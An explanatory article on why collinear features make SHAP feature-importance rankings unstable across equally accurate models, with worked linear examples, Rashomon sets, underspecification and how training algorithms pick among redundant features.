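# How multicollinearity makes SHAP feature attributions unstable while predictive accuracy stays the same

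## Collinearity, Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a share of the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Features are the columns of the data table, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Analysts average the size of these shares over many cases to rank the features by importance. Multicollinearity, or collinearity for short, occurs when a feature in the data can be predicted well from other features.

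When two features carry nearly the same information, a training algorithm can build an equally accurate model on either of them, and the SHAP ranking depends on which one the model uses. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the standard workflow as training a model, computing SHAP values and reporting the ranking. People then use the ranking to choose features for production systems, generate biomedical hypotheses and satisfy regulatory auditors, so it matters whether a second training run would produce the same order.

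### Correlation, duplicates and variance inflation

The correlation r between two features is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. At r = 1, the points of a scatter plot lie on a rising straight line, and the features are duplicates apart from their units. The square, r², is the share of one feature's variance that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% of the variance unaccounted for, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves about 2%.

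Caraker and colleagues point out that a tumour's radius, perimeter and area all measure the same geometry. If a tumour were perfectly round, its perimeter would be 2π times its radius, so the two would be perfectly collinear. Area grows with the square of the radius, but over a limited range the relation is almost linear. For round tumours with radii spread evenly between 10 and 20 millimetres, the correlation between radius and area is 0.996. The remaining curvature makes no difference to some models, such as decision trees, which make predictions by comparing features with thresholds. Every threshold on the radius of a round tumour has an equivalent threshold on its area. Real tumours have ragged outlines, so these relations are only approximate.

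Collinearity can be perfect even when every pairwise correlation is weak. Suppose ten features record the percentages of a household's budget that go to ten kinds of spending. They sum to 100, so any nine of them determine the tenth exactly. Yet if all ten vary to the same degree and every pair is equally correlated, the correlation between any two is only −0.11.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) catches this case. To compute it for one feature, an analyst fits a linear regression that predicts that feature from all the others and records R², the share of its variance that the regression accounts for. Then

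VIF = 1 / (1 − R²).

The name comes from what happens to the coefficients of a linear model. In ordinary least squares, the sampling variance of a feature's coefficient is

σ² / ((n − 1) s²) × VIF,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target, n the number of cases and s² the variance of the feature. The first factor is what the variance would be, at the same noise level, if the feature were uncorrelated with the rest. With only two features, R² is just r². A correlation of 0.9 gives 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.3. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small on a correlation chart, but it multiplies the variance of the coefficient by more than nine. In terms of standard errors, the uncertainty is 2.3 times what it would be without correlation in one case and 7.1 times in the other. For exact duplicates R² is 1, the VIF is infinite, and least squares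 has no unique solution.

Neither correlation nor the VIF involves the quantity that the model predicts. The SHAP library's notebook on the *bar plot* instead calls features redundant when a model could use either one and still reach the same accuracy. In its example, a model uses census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and the only two features with more than 50% redundancy are marital status and relationship to the rest of the household. This sense of redundancy matters most for what follows, since features can differ somewhat and still be interchangeable for the prediction task.

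### The Shapley value

The arithmetic behind SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, which studies groups of players who earn something together. For each coalition S, meaning any subset of the players, a value function v gives the amount v(S) that the coalition can earn on its own. The problem is to divide the whole group's earnings fairly among the players.

A group cannot always pay each player their marginal contribution, the amount by which the total would fall if they left, because these contributions may not add up to the total. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a game in which the full group earns 1 and every smaller coalition earns nothing. The total falls from 1 to 0 if any player leaves, so each player has a marginal contribution of 1, and a group of n players would have to pay out n when it has only 1.

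Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953: average a player's marginal contribution over all the coalitions that the player might join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For player i in a group N of n players, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

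with the sum running over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one.

The second bracket is the marginal contribution, which is what the coalition earns with player i minus what it earns without. The first bracket is a weight, which is easiest to read as a probability. If the players enter a room one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, the weight is the probability that player i finds exactly the members of S already there. This happens when those |S| players come first, in any of |S|! orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players come after player i, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the probability is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. With two players, the weight is 1/2 for arriving first and 1/2 for arriving second. With three, it is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both. In the all-or-nothing game, only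 the last player to arrive adds anything, and each player is last in one order out of n, so each receives 1/n.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole payoff. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition of the others receive the same share. The dummy property means that a player who never adds anything to any coalition receives zero. Additivity means that when the payoff is the sum of two separate games, a player's share is the sum of their shares in each. Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value* lists Shapley's original axioms as three, because the first combines efficiency and the dummy property. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) showed that the formula is still unique when the axioms are required only within the family of games generated by one given game, rather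 than for every possible game.

### From games to predictions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating a prediction as a game of this kind. The players are the features, and there is a separate game for each case. For a case with feature values x, the payoff v(S) is the output of the model f when only the features in S are known. With every feature known this is the ordinary prediction f(x). With none known it is the average prediction, or base value. The SHAP value φᵢ is feature i's Shapley share of the difference, so that

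f(x) = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

Lundberg and Lee call this equation local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only explanations of this additive form that satisfy local accuracy and two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's share cannot fall.

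Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling in the unknown ones. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known values, then simplify the computation by treating the features as independent. Under this simplification, the model runs once for each row of background data, a sample of other cases. Each run uses the case's own values for the features in S and the background row's values for the rest, and v(S) is the average output. This is marginal SHAP, which the SHAP library calls interventional. Conditional SHAP keeps the original definition and fills in values that are likely given the known ones.

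Marginal SHAP can be computed on correlated data, and the Shapley properties hold for the result. Independence is the condition under which marginal and conditional SHAP must agree. The common statement that SHAP assumes independent features, which appears in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023), is therefore slightly loose. The choice of background rows is also part of the definition of SHAP values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a different background distribution means a different value function, and so a different set of correct attributions.

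Computing SHAP values directly is slow because each feature needs its marginal contribution to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, which is about 537 million for 30 features. General-purpose estimators therefore sample coalitions, which introduces some sampling error. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, published a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, now usually called TreeSHAP. These models include random forests, which average many trees, and gradient boosting, which adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. TreeSHAP uses the trees' branching structure to compute exact SHAP values in polynomial time. For their kidney-disease data, with 10,745 patient visits and 333 features, they estimated that basic explanations would take almost two days of processor time with the older general methods. TreeSHAP's speed helped make SHAP rankings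 routine for tree models.

In the current version of the SHAP library, the value function TreeSHAP uses depends on whether the analyst supplies background data. With background data, TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP values, and the maintainers suggest using 100 to 1,000 rows. Without it, TreeSHAP weights the branches of each tree by the number of training cases that went down them, which was the default in the 2019 paper. Two articles that both report TreeSHAP values may therefore use different value functions, and readers can tell only if the methods sections mention the background data.

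### The SHAP values of a linear model

The calculation is short for a linear model with two features, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the features in the background data. The two features form four coalitions, and the last column of the table gives the value of each for an invented risk score, −4 + 0.2 × radius + 0.05 × perimeter, with both measurements in millimetres. The background averages are 14 for radius and 88 for perimeter, and the patient's tumour has radius 20 and perimeter 126.

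| Known features | v(S) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none | b + w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ | 3.2 |
| x₁ only | b + w₁x₁ + w₂μ₂ | 4.4 |
| x₂ only | b + w₁μ₁ + w₂x₂ | 5.1 |
| both | b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 6.3 |

With two players both weights in the Shapley formula are ½, so

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]
= ½ w₁(x₁ − μ₁) + ½ w₁(x₁ − μ₁)
= w₁(x₁ − μ₁).

The marginal SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. In the example, the value is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for radius and 0.05 × 38 = 1.9 for perimeter. They sum to 3.1, the difference between the patient's score of 6.3 and the base value of 3.2.

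By additivity, the result holds for any number of features. A linear model is a sum of terms that each involve one feature. In the game for a single term, all the other features are dummies, so by efficiency the term's own feature receives the term's entire deviation from its average. Lundberg and Lee state the same formula as a corollary, but they give the base value as b. It should be b plus the sum of the terms wⱼμⱼ, so their version is right only when that sum is zero.

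The correlation between the two features does not appear in this derivation. When radius is known and perimeter is not, the second term averages to w₂μ₂ whatever the radius is, because the perimeters come from the background rows regardless of radius. But correlation still affects the SHAP values through the coefficients. For a fixed patient and fixed background, x₁ − μ₁ is a constant, so the sampling variance of φ₁ is (x₁ − μ₁)² times the sampling variance of w₁. Collinearity therefore multiplies the variance of the SHAP value by the same factor as the variance of the coefficient. At a correlation of 0.99 between two features, that factor is 50.3.

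### What symmetry covers

The symmetry property gives equal shares to players that add the same amount to every coalition. It does not guarantee that SHAP will split the credit evenly between radius and perimeter, even if the two features hold the same information.

Marginal SHAP need not give duplicate features equal credit, because the symmetry axiom applies to the value function, which marginal SHAP derives from the model's formula. Jackson and colleagues call two players interchangeable if they contribute the same amount to every coalition of the others. Two features meet this condition when the model uses them identically and the case being explained has equivalent values for both. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row. For the model 2x₁ + 2x₂, their marginal SHAP values are equal. The model 4x₁ makes the same prediction in every row, but x₂ adds nothing to any coalition, so it is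 a dummy and the Shapley axioms require its share to be zero. Conditional SHAP would divide the credit equally in both models, since knowing one duplicate means knowing the other. The documentation for the SHAP library's linear explainer describes its correlation-aware option as a way to share credit among correlated features.

The unequal split is therefore a correct description of the model 4x₁, but not of the data or of radius and perimeter themselves. The Shapley axioms do not prevent someone from misreading it that way, because their guarantees, as Caraker and colleagues note, are conditional on a fixed model. The consistency axiom does compare two models, but it constrains their attributions only when a feature's contribution is at least as large in one model as in the other for every subset of the other features. It does not determine which of the two models a training run will produce.

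### One case and the whole dataset

Everything so far concerns a single prediction. The familiar SHAP bar chart summarises many of them. For each feature j it shows the global importance

Iⱼ = (|φⱼ| for case 1 + |φⱼ| for case 2 + … + |φⱼ| for case m) / m,

the mean absolute SHAP value over m cases. The absolute value is necessary because contributions in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. In a linear model, the plain average of wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) over the background data is exactly zero for every feature. With the absolute value, global importance becomes |wⱼ| times the feature's average distance from its mean. If tumour radius in the invented example typically lies 3 millimetres from its mean, and perimeter 19, their importances are 0.6 and 0.95. Perimeter ranks first despite its smaller coefficient, because it varies over a wider range. All SHAP values are in the units of the model's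 output, which is what makes features with different units comparable at all. (For classifiers built with the boosting library XGBoost, that output is by default the log-odds of the outcome and not its probability.)

Global importance is an average, so it hides how a feature's effects are spread across individuals. A feature that shifts every patient's score by 0.1 has the same global importance as one that shifts one patient in a hundred by 10 and has no effect on the others. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found features with rare but large effects in a mortality model trained on 14,407 people, where many medical test values had low global importance but mattered a great deal for particular individuals. A global ranking can also be stable while the explanations of individual cases are not. Conversely, when two features have almost equal averages, a tiny change in either can swap their ranks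 even though individual explanations barely change.

Salih and colleagues show how much SHAP rankings can differ between models of similar quality. They trained four kinds of classifier to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features of 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The four had comparable accuracy. Body mass index ranked last in the decision tree and the logistic regression, seventh in the support vector machine and third in the gradient-boosting model. On a second dataset, a survey of 500 airline passengers with 22 features, three of the classifiers had accuracies between 0.84 and 0.86. Type of travel ranked third in two of them and tenth in the other.

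Many features in both datasets were collinear, and Salih and colleagues name collinearity as one reason for caution. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of collinearity, because a logistic regression and a decision tree represent different kinds of relationships and could rank features differently even if all the features were independent.

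## Why accuracy cannot tell the models apart

An invented example with a known answer isolates the effect of collinearity. Suppose that

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise,

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation ρ is 0.99, and the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both. The candidate models are all linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the measure of error is the mean squared error on new cases from the same source. The best coefficients are (1, 1). Their error is 1.000, which is the variance of the noise.

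Now move an amount d of coefficient from x₂ to x₁, giving (1 + d, 1 − d). Each prediction changes by d(x₁ − x₂). Because the noise is independent of this change, the error rises by the average of its square, which is d² times the variance of x₁ − x₂. That variance is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, so

extra error = 2d²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.99 and d = 0.5, the extra error is 0.005, so the coefficients (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) both have an error of 1.005. If the two features have the same distribution, their global SHAP importances are proportional to the sizes of their coefficients, so the importance ratio is 3:1 for the first model and 1:3 for the second. Even (2, 0), which doesn't use x₂, has an error of only 1.020. R², the share of the target's variance that a model accounts for, is 0.799 for (1, 1), 0.798 for both (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and 0.795 for (2, 0).

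A bigger test set can separate some of these models but not others. If the noise is normally distributed, it takes about 3,200 test cases for the gap in error between models (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) to reach two standard errors, even when both models predict the same cases. No number of test cases can reliably separate (1.5, 0.5) from (0.5, 1.5), because their expected errors are equal.

### The valley

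Picture the error as the height of a landscape, with w₁ running east and w₂ running north. For correlated features the landscape is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at (1, 1). Write s for the change in the sum of the coefficients and t for the change in their difference, w₁ − w₂. Then

extra error = ½(1 + ρ)s² + ½(1 − ρ)t²,

or 0.995s² + 0.005t² in the example. Raising the sum by 1, as in (1.5, 1.5), costs 0.995. Changing the difference by 1 costs 0.005, about 200 times less. The floor of the valley runs in the direction in which one feature gains exactly what the other loses. With uncorrelated features the valley would be a round bowl, and with exact duplicates its floor would be level and endless.

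The valley has the same shape wherever its lowest point is. Suppose that only x₁ affects the target, with a coefficient of 2. A model that splits the coefficient evenly between x₁ and x₂ has an extra error of 0.02, and one that relies entirely on x₂ has an extra error of 0.08.

Training on a finite sample adds uncertainty about where the lowest point is. With n cases, the least-squares estimates have standard errors of about √(2 / (n(1 + ρ))) for the sum of the coefficients and √(2 / (n(1 − ρ))) for their difference. For 400 cases these are 0.05 and 0.71. The estimated sum therefore stays near 2, but the estimated difference varies widely from sample to sample. In about one sample in six, the SHAP importance ratio is 3:1 or more in favor of one feature or the other.

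These fitted models lose very little accuracy. On average, the error in the sum adds 0.995 × 0.0025 to the test error, and the error in the difference adds 0.005 × 0.5. Each product is 0.0025, so the expected extra test error is 0.005, the same as for uncorrelated features. The correlation cancels out because the variance of the difference grows as 1/(1 − ρ), while the test error added by a given error in the difference shrinks as 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.9999, the standard error of the difference would be 7.1, but the expected extra test error would still be 0.005.

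More data does shorten the stretch of valley in which the estimates fall, as long as the features are not exact duplicates. But matching the precision that 400 uncorrelated cases would give for the difference takes 40,000 cases at a correlation of 0.99. (How a training algorithm settles on one point in the valley is the subject of the next section.)

### Metrics that depend only on predictions

Accuracy, calibration (how well predicted risks match observed frequencies) and AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) depend only on predictions and outcomes, as squared error does. If two models give the same prediction for every row, they have the same value on every such metric. Cross-validation, which trains repeatedly on one part of the data and tests on the rest, averages such metrics over held-out rows, so it cannot tell the models apart either.

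Two models that make nearly the same predictions have nearly the same error, because their root-mean-square errors can differ by at most the root-mean-square gap between their predictions. For the models with coefficients (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), that gap is 0.14, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

Marginal SHAP can distinguish such models because it runs them on rows that do not occur in the data. For example, both models predict 4 when x₁ = x₂ = 2. When only x₁ is known and x₂ comes from background data with an average of 0, the average output is 3 for one model and 1 for the other. In the data, the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a row like (2, 0) lies 14 standard deviations out. Held-out data contain no such rows, so a metric computed on held-out data does not measure how a model behaves on them.

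A valley of this kind appears in a health study by Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*. Their logistic regression used 20 features of 1,961 Mexican adults to predict who had a slow gait, a weak grip or poor balance. The features included systolic blood pressure, diastolic blood pressure and pulse pressure, which is systolic minus diastolic. Adding any number c to the coefficient of pulse pressure, subtracting c from that of systolic pressure and adding c to that of diastolic pressure leaves every prediction unchanged.

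The study's regression penalised large coefficients, and its cross-validated error was "virtually flat" over several orders of magnitude of penalty strength. For the SHAP analysis, the researchers chose a strongly penalised version with an AUC of 0.749, compared with 0.751 for the version tuned for prediction. They then refitted it on 1,000 resampled datasets. Age ranked first throughout its 95% interval. Body mass index ranked 12th of 20 in the main analysis, but its interval ran from 8th to 20th. The researchers attribute that spread to both collinearity and small SHAP values, since features with small values swap ranks easily.

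### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, used the name Rashomon Effect for the existence of many different models with about the same error. Given 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a regression, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three equations in which only one variable, x₈, appeared twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three input variables, using different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that analysts therefore cannot determine which model generated the data.

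Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. For a class of models F, a reference model and a margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε }.

In the two-feature example, if the reference model is (1, 1) and the margin is 1% of its error (ε = 0.01), the Rashomon set is a thin ellipse along the valley floor. It contains models with importance ratios from nearly 6:1 to nearly 1:6. If the features were uncorrelated, the same margin would allow ratios only up to 1.15:1.

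Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give the corresponding ellipsoid for every linear model, and for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. With ŵ for the best-fitting coefficients, the set contains every w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ) ≤ ε,

where ε is now the margin above the lowest error on the sample. When the features have mean 0 and variance 1, A is their correlation matrix, and the most extreme values of the coefficient wⱼ in the set are

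ŵⱼ ± √(ε × VIFⱼ).

In the example the VIF is 50.3, so w₁ ranges over 1 ± 0.71. The VIF also determines how much a coefficient can vary among equally good models. Multiplying the coefficient's range by the feature's distance from its mean gives the range of a case's SHAP value.

Fisher and colleagues use the set to replace a single importance score with a range. Their measure, model reliance, is the factor by which a model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled across cases so that the feature carries no information. In the example, the model reliance on x₁ is 3.0 for (1, 1), 8.8 for (2, 0) and 1.0, meaning no reliance, for (0, 2). All three models lie within a margin of 0.02. The range does not depend on the algorithm used to fit the model.

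The range of a feature's importance across near-optimal models depends on the chosen class F and margin as well as on the data. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared near-optimal decision trees with near-optimal models from several classes. For one feature about prior offences, most of the trees had a scaled importance near zero or near one, while many models in the mixed set had values between 0.25 and 0.6.

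The mirror-image pair (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) has a counterpart in almost any class of models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model exchanges their attributions and leaves its expected error unchanged. The model class must allow the swap, as neural networks and tree ensembles do. Exact symmetry is rare in real data, but near-symmetry is enough to keep the two models' errors close, because error changes little along the valley. If the true coefficients were 1.2 and 0.8, swapping them in the model would increase its error by 0.0032.

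Laberge and colleagues show the effect in neural networks. They generated 1,000 cases in which two features had a correlation of 0.75 and played identical roles in the target, and trained five small networks. All five predicted well: the target's standard deviation was 4.91, and the networks' typical errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. For one case where the two features had equal values, four of the networks gave the larger SHAP value to x₂ and one gave it to x₁. That network had the second-lowest error of the five, so it could not be ruled out for poor accuracy.

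The size of a Rashomon set does not reliably indicate how much its models disagree about feature importance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks on each of five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time. On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually produced a smaller Rashomon set, with fewer networks performing close to the best one, than varying the order of the training data. Yet the most important features generally differed more among the networks with different starting weights, even where those networks predicted the same class. The study used four attribution methods other than SHAP and did not isolate the effect of collinearity. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier findings that models with near-identical overall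 performance can produce conflicting explanations of the same decision.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined what happens when someone deploys one of these equally good models. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar error on held-out data. The pipeline includes the model class, the training data, the algorithm and the check on held-out cases.

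Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, whereas a Rashomon set is defined for a prediction problem and contains every good model in the class, whether or not any algorithm would find it. The two ideas overlap, and Laberge and colleagues treat them as the same. Ordinary least squares, for instance, returns the same coefficients each time it runs on the same 400 cases, even though very different coefficients would fit almost as well. Retraining therefore gives a lower bound on how much good models can differ, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their own retraining tests conservative.

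Underspecification differs from cases where the wrong feature really does improve accuracy on the training data. One skin-cancer model, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and any accurate model trained on those images would tend to share the defect. When a pipeline is underspecified, the models it produces have different defects, and some may have none.

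Flat directions can arise without correlated features. In a standard epidemic model, early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the daily transmission rate minus one over the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 51%. D'Amour and colleagues found that parameter pairs with identical early fits could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

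In the two-feature example, higher accuracy leaves less room for models to disagree if it comes from less noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, the coefficients (1.5, 0.5) have an error of 0.015 against a best possible 0.010, and a modest test set would show the difference. Exactly duplicated features, however, stay interchangeable at any noise level. D'Amour (2021) argues in *Revisiting Rashomon* that accuracy gains have in practice left more room for disagreement, because in fields such as image recognition they came from much larger model classes, which contain more ways to predict well.

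### Data in which the correlation breaks

The coefficients (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) make different predictions wherever x₁ and x₂ differ. If y still equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise, but the new cases come from a source where the features are less correlated, the formula for the extra error still holds, with the new correlation in place of 0.99.

| Coefficients | Importance ratio, x₁ : x₂ | Error at ρ = 0.99 | at ρ = 0.9 | at ρ = 0.5 | at ρ = 0 |
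|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 : 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 3 : 1 | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 1 : 3 | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| (2, 0) | all x₁ | 1.020 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

With independent features, (1.5, 0.5) has an error of 1.5, which is 50% higher than the best model's. If the features stay correlated in the cases where people use the model, the choice between them affects the explanation but not the predictions.

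The mirror-image models still have equal errors in every column. Each misses the truth by half of x₁ − x₂, in opposite directions, so their average squared errors are equal on any data. The models differ in the sign of their errors. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, the average outcome is 1, and the two models predict 1.5 and 0.5.

Shuffling one column of the existing test set also breaks the correlation, but the recorded outcomes still reflect the original values, so the test can favour the wrong model. When x₁ is shuffled, the correct model (1, 1) has an error of 3.0, while (0, 2), which ignores x₁, keeps its error of 1.02. A valid test needs real outcomes for cases in which the features differ.

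D'Amour and colleagues call evaluations like this stress tests, because they test behaviour that evaluation on ordinary held-out data misses. They ran one on genetic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often nearly collinear, so researchers usually group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure from UK Biobank data, choosing different representatives each time. All 1,000 performed about equally well on held-out British participants.

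The scores' performance varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so the British results were almost useless for picking a score that would transfer. The standard method of choosing representatives was slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the non-British data. Correlations between neighbouring variants differ between populations, which is the kind of break shown in the table. The groups may also have differed in other ways, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

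Tests of this kind need data in which the usual relationship between the features does not hold, and sometimes no such data exist. In perfectly round tumours, the radius determines the perimeter, so no new patient's data could show whether a model should rely on one or the other.

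## How training chooses among redundant features

A training algorithm has to return a single model, even when no test data could show whether that model should rely on a tumour's radius or its perimeter. Something other than accuracy then determines which feature the model relies on. In linear regression, it is noise in the training sample. In other methods, it can be a tie-breaking rule, a random seed, or the initial weights.

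### Least squares and the lasso

Least squares is deterministic, so its coefficients vary only because the training rows do. In the earlier example, where y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, and there are 400 training rows, chance correlation between the noise and x₁ − x₂ can produce coefficients of (1.35, 0.65) in one sample and (0.65, 1.35) in the next.

When two features are exact duplicates, least squares has no unique solution, so the coefficients depend on the software. R's lm function drops whichever duplicate comes later, while NumPy's lstsq function returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which splits the weight evenly.

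The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. It minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues state that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which would make the importance ratio infinite at any correlation above zero.

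The lasso has no built-in preference for using only one of two correlated features, because moving weight between them leaves the penalty unchanged while both coefficients are positive. In that case, for features scaled to a variance of 1, it subtracts λ/(1 + ρ) from each least-squares coefficient, where λ is the penalty strength and ρ is the correlation between the features. With λ = 0.1 and ρ close to 1, a least-squares solution of (1.4, 0.6) becomes (1.35, 0.55), which keeps both features. When noise has pushed one least-squares coefficient below zero, as in (2.3, −0.3), the lasso sets that coefficient to zero and returns (1.90, 0).

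How often the lasso drops one of two correlated features depends on their correlation and on the true coefficients. With 400 cases and λ = 0.1, it drops one in under 1% of samples at a correlation of 0.99, but in about 40% at 0.999. If only x₁ affects the target, with a coefficient of 2, the lasso drops x₂ in 56% of samples at a correlation of 0.99. When the features are exact duplicates, the lasso has no unique solution. A common solver starts with all coefficients at zero and updates them one at a time, so the column updated first keeps all the weight. The other column then has a SHAP value of zero for every case.

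### Single trees and random forests

A decision tree algorithm splits the training cases at a threshold on one feature, then splits each part again. For each split, it computes the gain of every candidate feature and threshold, which in regression is the reduction in squared error, and chooses the one with the largest gain. A feature that the tree never splits on has a marginal SHAP value of zero.

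If tumours were perfectly round, splits on radius and perimeter would have equal gains, and the software would have to break the tie. According to *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, an answer on the forum of an online machine-learning course, scikit-learn's decision trees, random forests and standard gradient boosting pick among tied features at random. Its faster histogram-based boosting always takes whichever tied feature it examines first, so changing the order of the columns could change the SHAP ranking. For real tumours the gains differ slightly, and a few cases near the threshold can decide which feature has the larger gain.

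Training can clearly favor one of several redundant features when the others carry less information. *Understand your dataset with XGBoost*, a tutorial by XGBoost's developers Chen, He and colleagues, uses data on 84 arthritis patients that include age in years. It adds less informative columns that round age to decades or divide patients into young and old. In a model boosted for ten rounds, age in years accounted for 62% of the total gain, and each added column for less than 2%.

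A random forest trains each tree separately on its own random resample of the rows, usually with a random selection of features at each split. If each of T trees picks one of two duplicates at random, each duplicate's share of the trees averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 50/√T percentage points, or 5 points for 100 trees and 1.6 points for 1,000. Caraker and colleagues likewise give a rate of 1/√T for the importance ratio's approach to 1.

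Adding trees does not remove the effect of the training sample, because all the resamples come from the same rows. If radius happens to fit those rows slightly better than perimeter, the trees will split on it more often. Even when credit is divided evenly, the two features have almost equal importance, so their order can still change between training runs.

### Gradient boosting, tree by tree

Gradient boosting trains its trees in sequence. In regression, the model starts as the average of the target. The algorithm subtracts the current predictions from the actual values, fits a small tree to these residuals, multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate η, and adds the result to the model. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

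In their paper on first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues argue that this sequence favours whichever feature the first tree happens to use. Suppose the first tree splits on radius. The split removes part of radius's signal from the residuals, and because perimeter carries the same signal, perimeter becomes less useful too. They argue that radius still keeps a slight advantage, because the residuals now have a structure that suits the feature already in use, and that this advantage compounds over many trees.

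Their worked example does not establish this. It replaces each tree with a straight-line fit on a single feature, so a feature's gain is the square of its covariance with the residuals. The target is A plus noise, and B has a correlation of ρ with A. After a first step on A, the gains are (1 − η)² for A and ρ²(1 − η)² for B. A's gain is larger by a factor of 1/ρ², or 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9. The ratio was the same before the first step, when the gains were 1 and ρ². A leads because it determines the target, and choosing it first does not increase this ratio.

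A fairer test gives both features the same true effect, as in y = x₁ + x₂ + noise. If the model so far has coefficients w₁ and w₂, then

covariance of the residuals with x₁ − covariance with x₂ = (1 − ρ)(w₂ − w₁).

When x₁ has more weight than x₂, the right-hand side is negative, so x₂ has the larger gain. Straight-line boosting therefore corrects an early lead. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that in this symmetric case it moves back and forth between the two features and no concentration builds up.

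The correction is weak, however. At a correlation of 0.99, a lead of 0.2 in the coefficients changes the covariances by only 0.002. In 400 training cases, chance correlation between the noise and x₁ − x₂ typically changes them by 0.007. Boosting therefore moves toward the lopsided least-squares solution for that sample, which can concentrate the credit on one feature even if that feature gained no advantage from being chosen first.

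Even after one tree splits on A, an exact duplicate B ties with it at every threshold in the next tree. Being chosen first therefore gives A no advantage, and the tie-breaking rule decides how the credit is divided. If ties always go to A, it gets all the credit. If the software breaks ties at random in every tree, the credit spreads across both features, as in a random forest. Chen and colleagues say that boosting puts all the importance on one of two perfectly correlated features, though they add that "reality is not always that simple".

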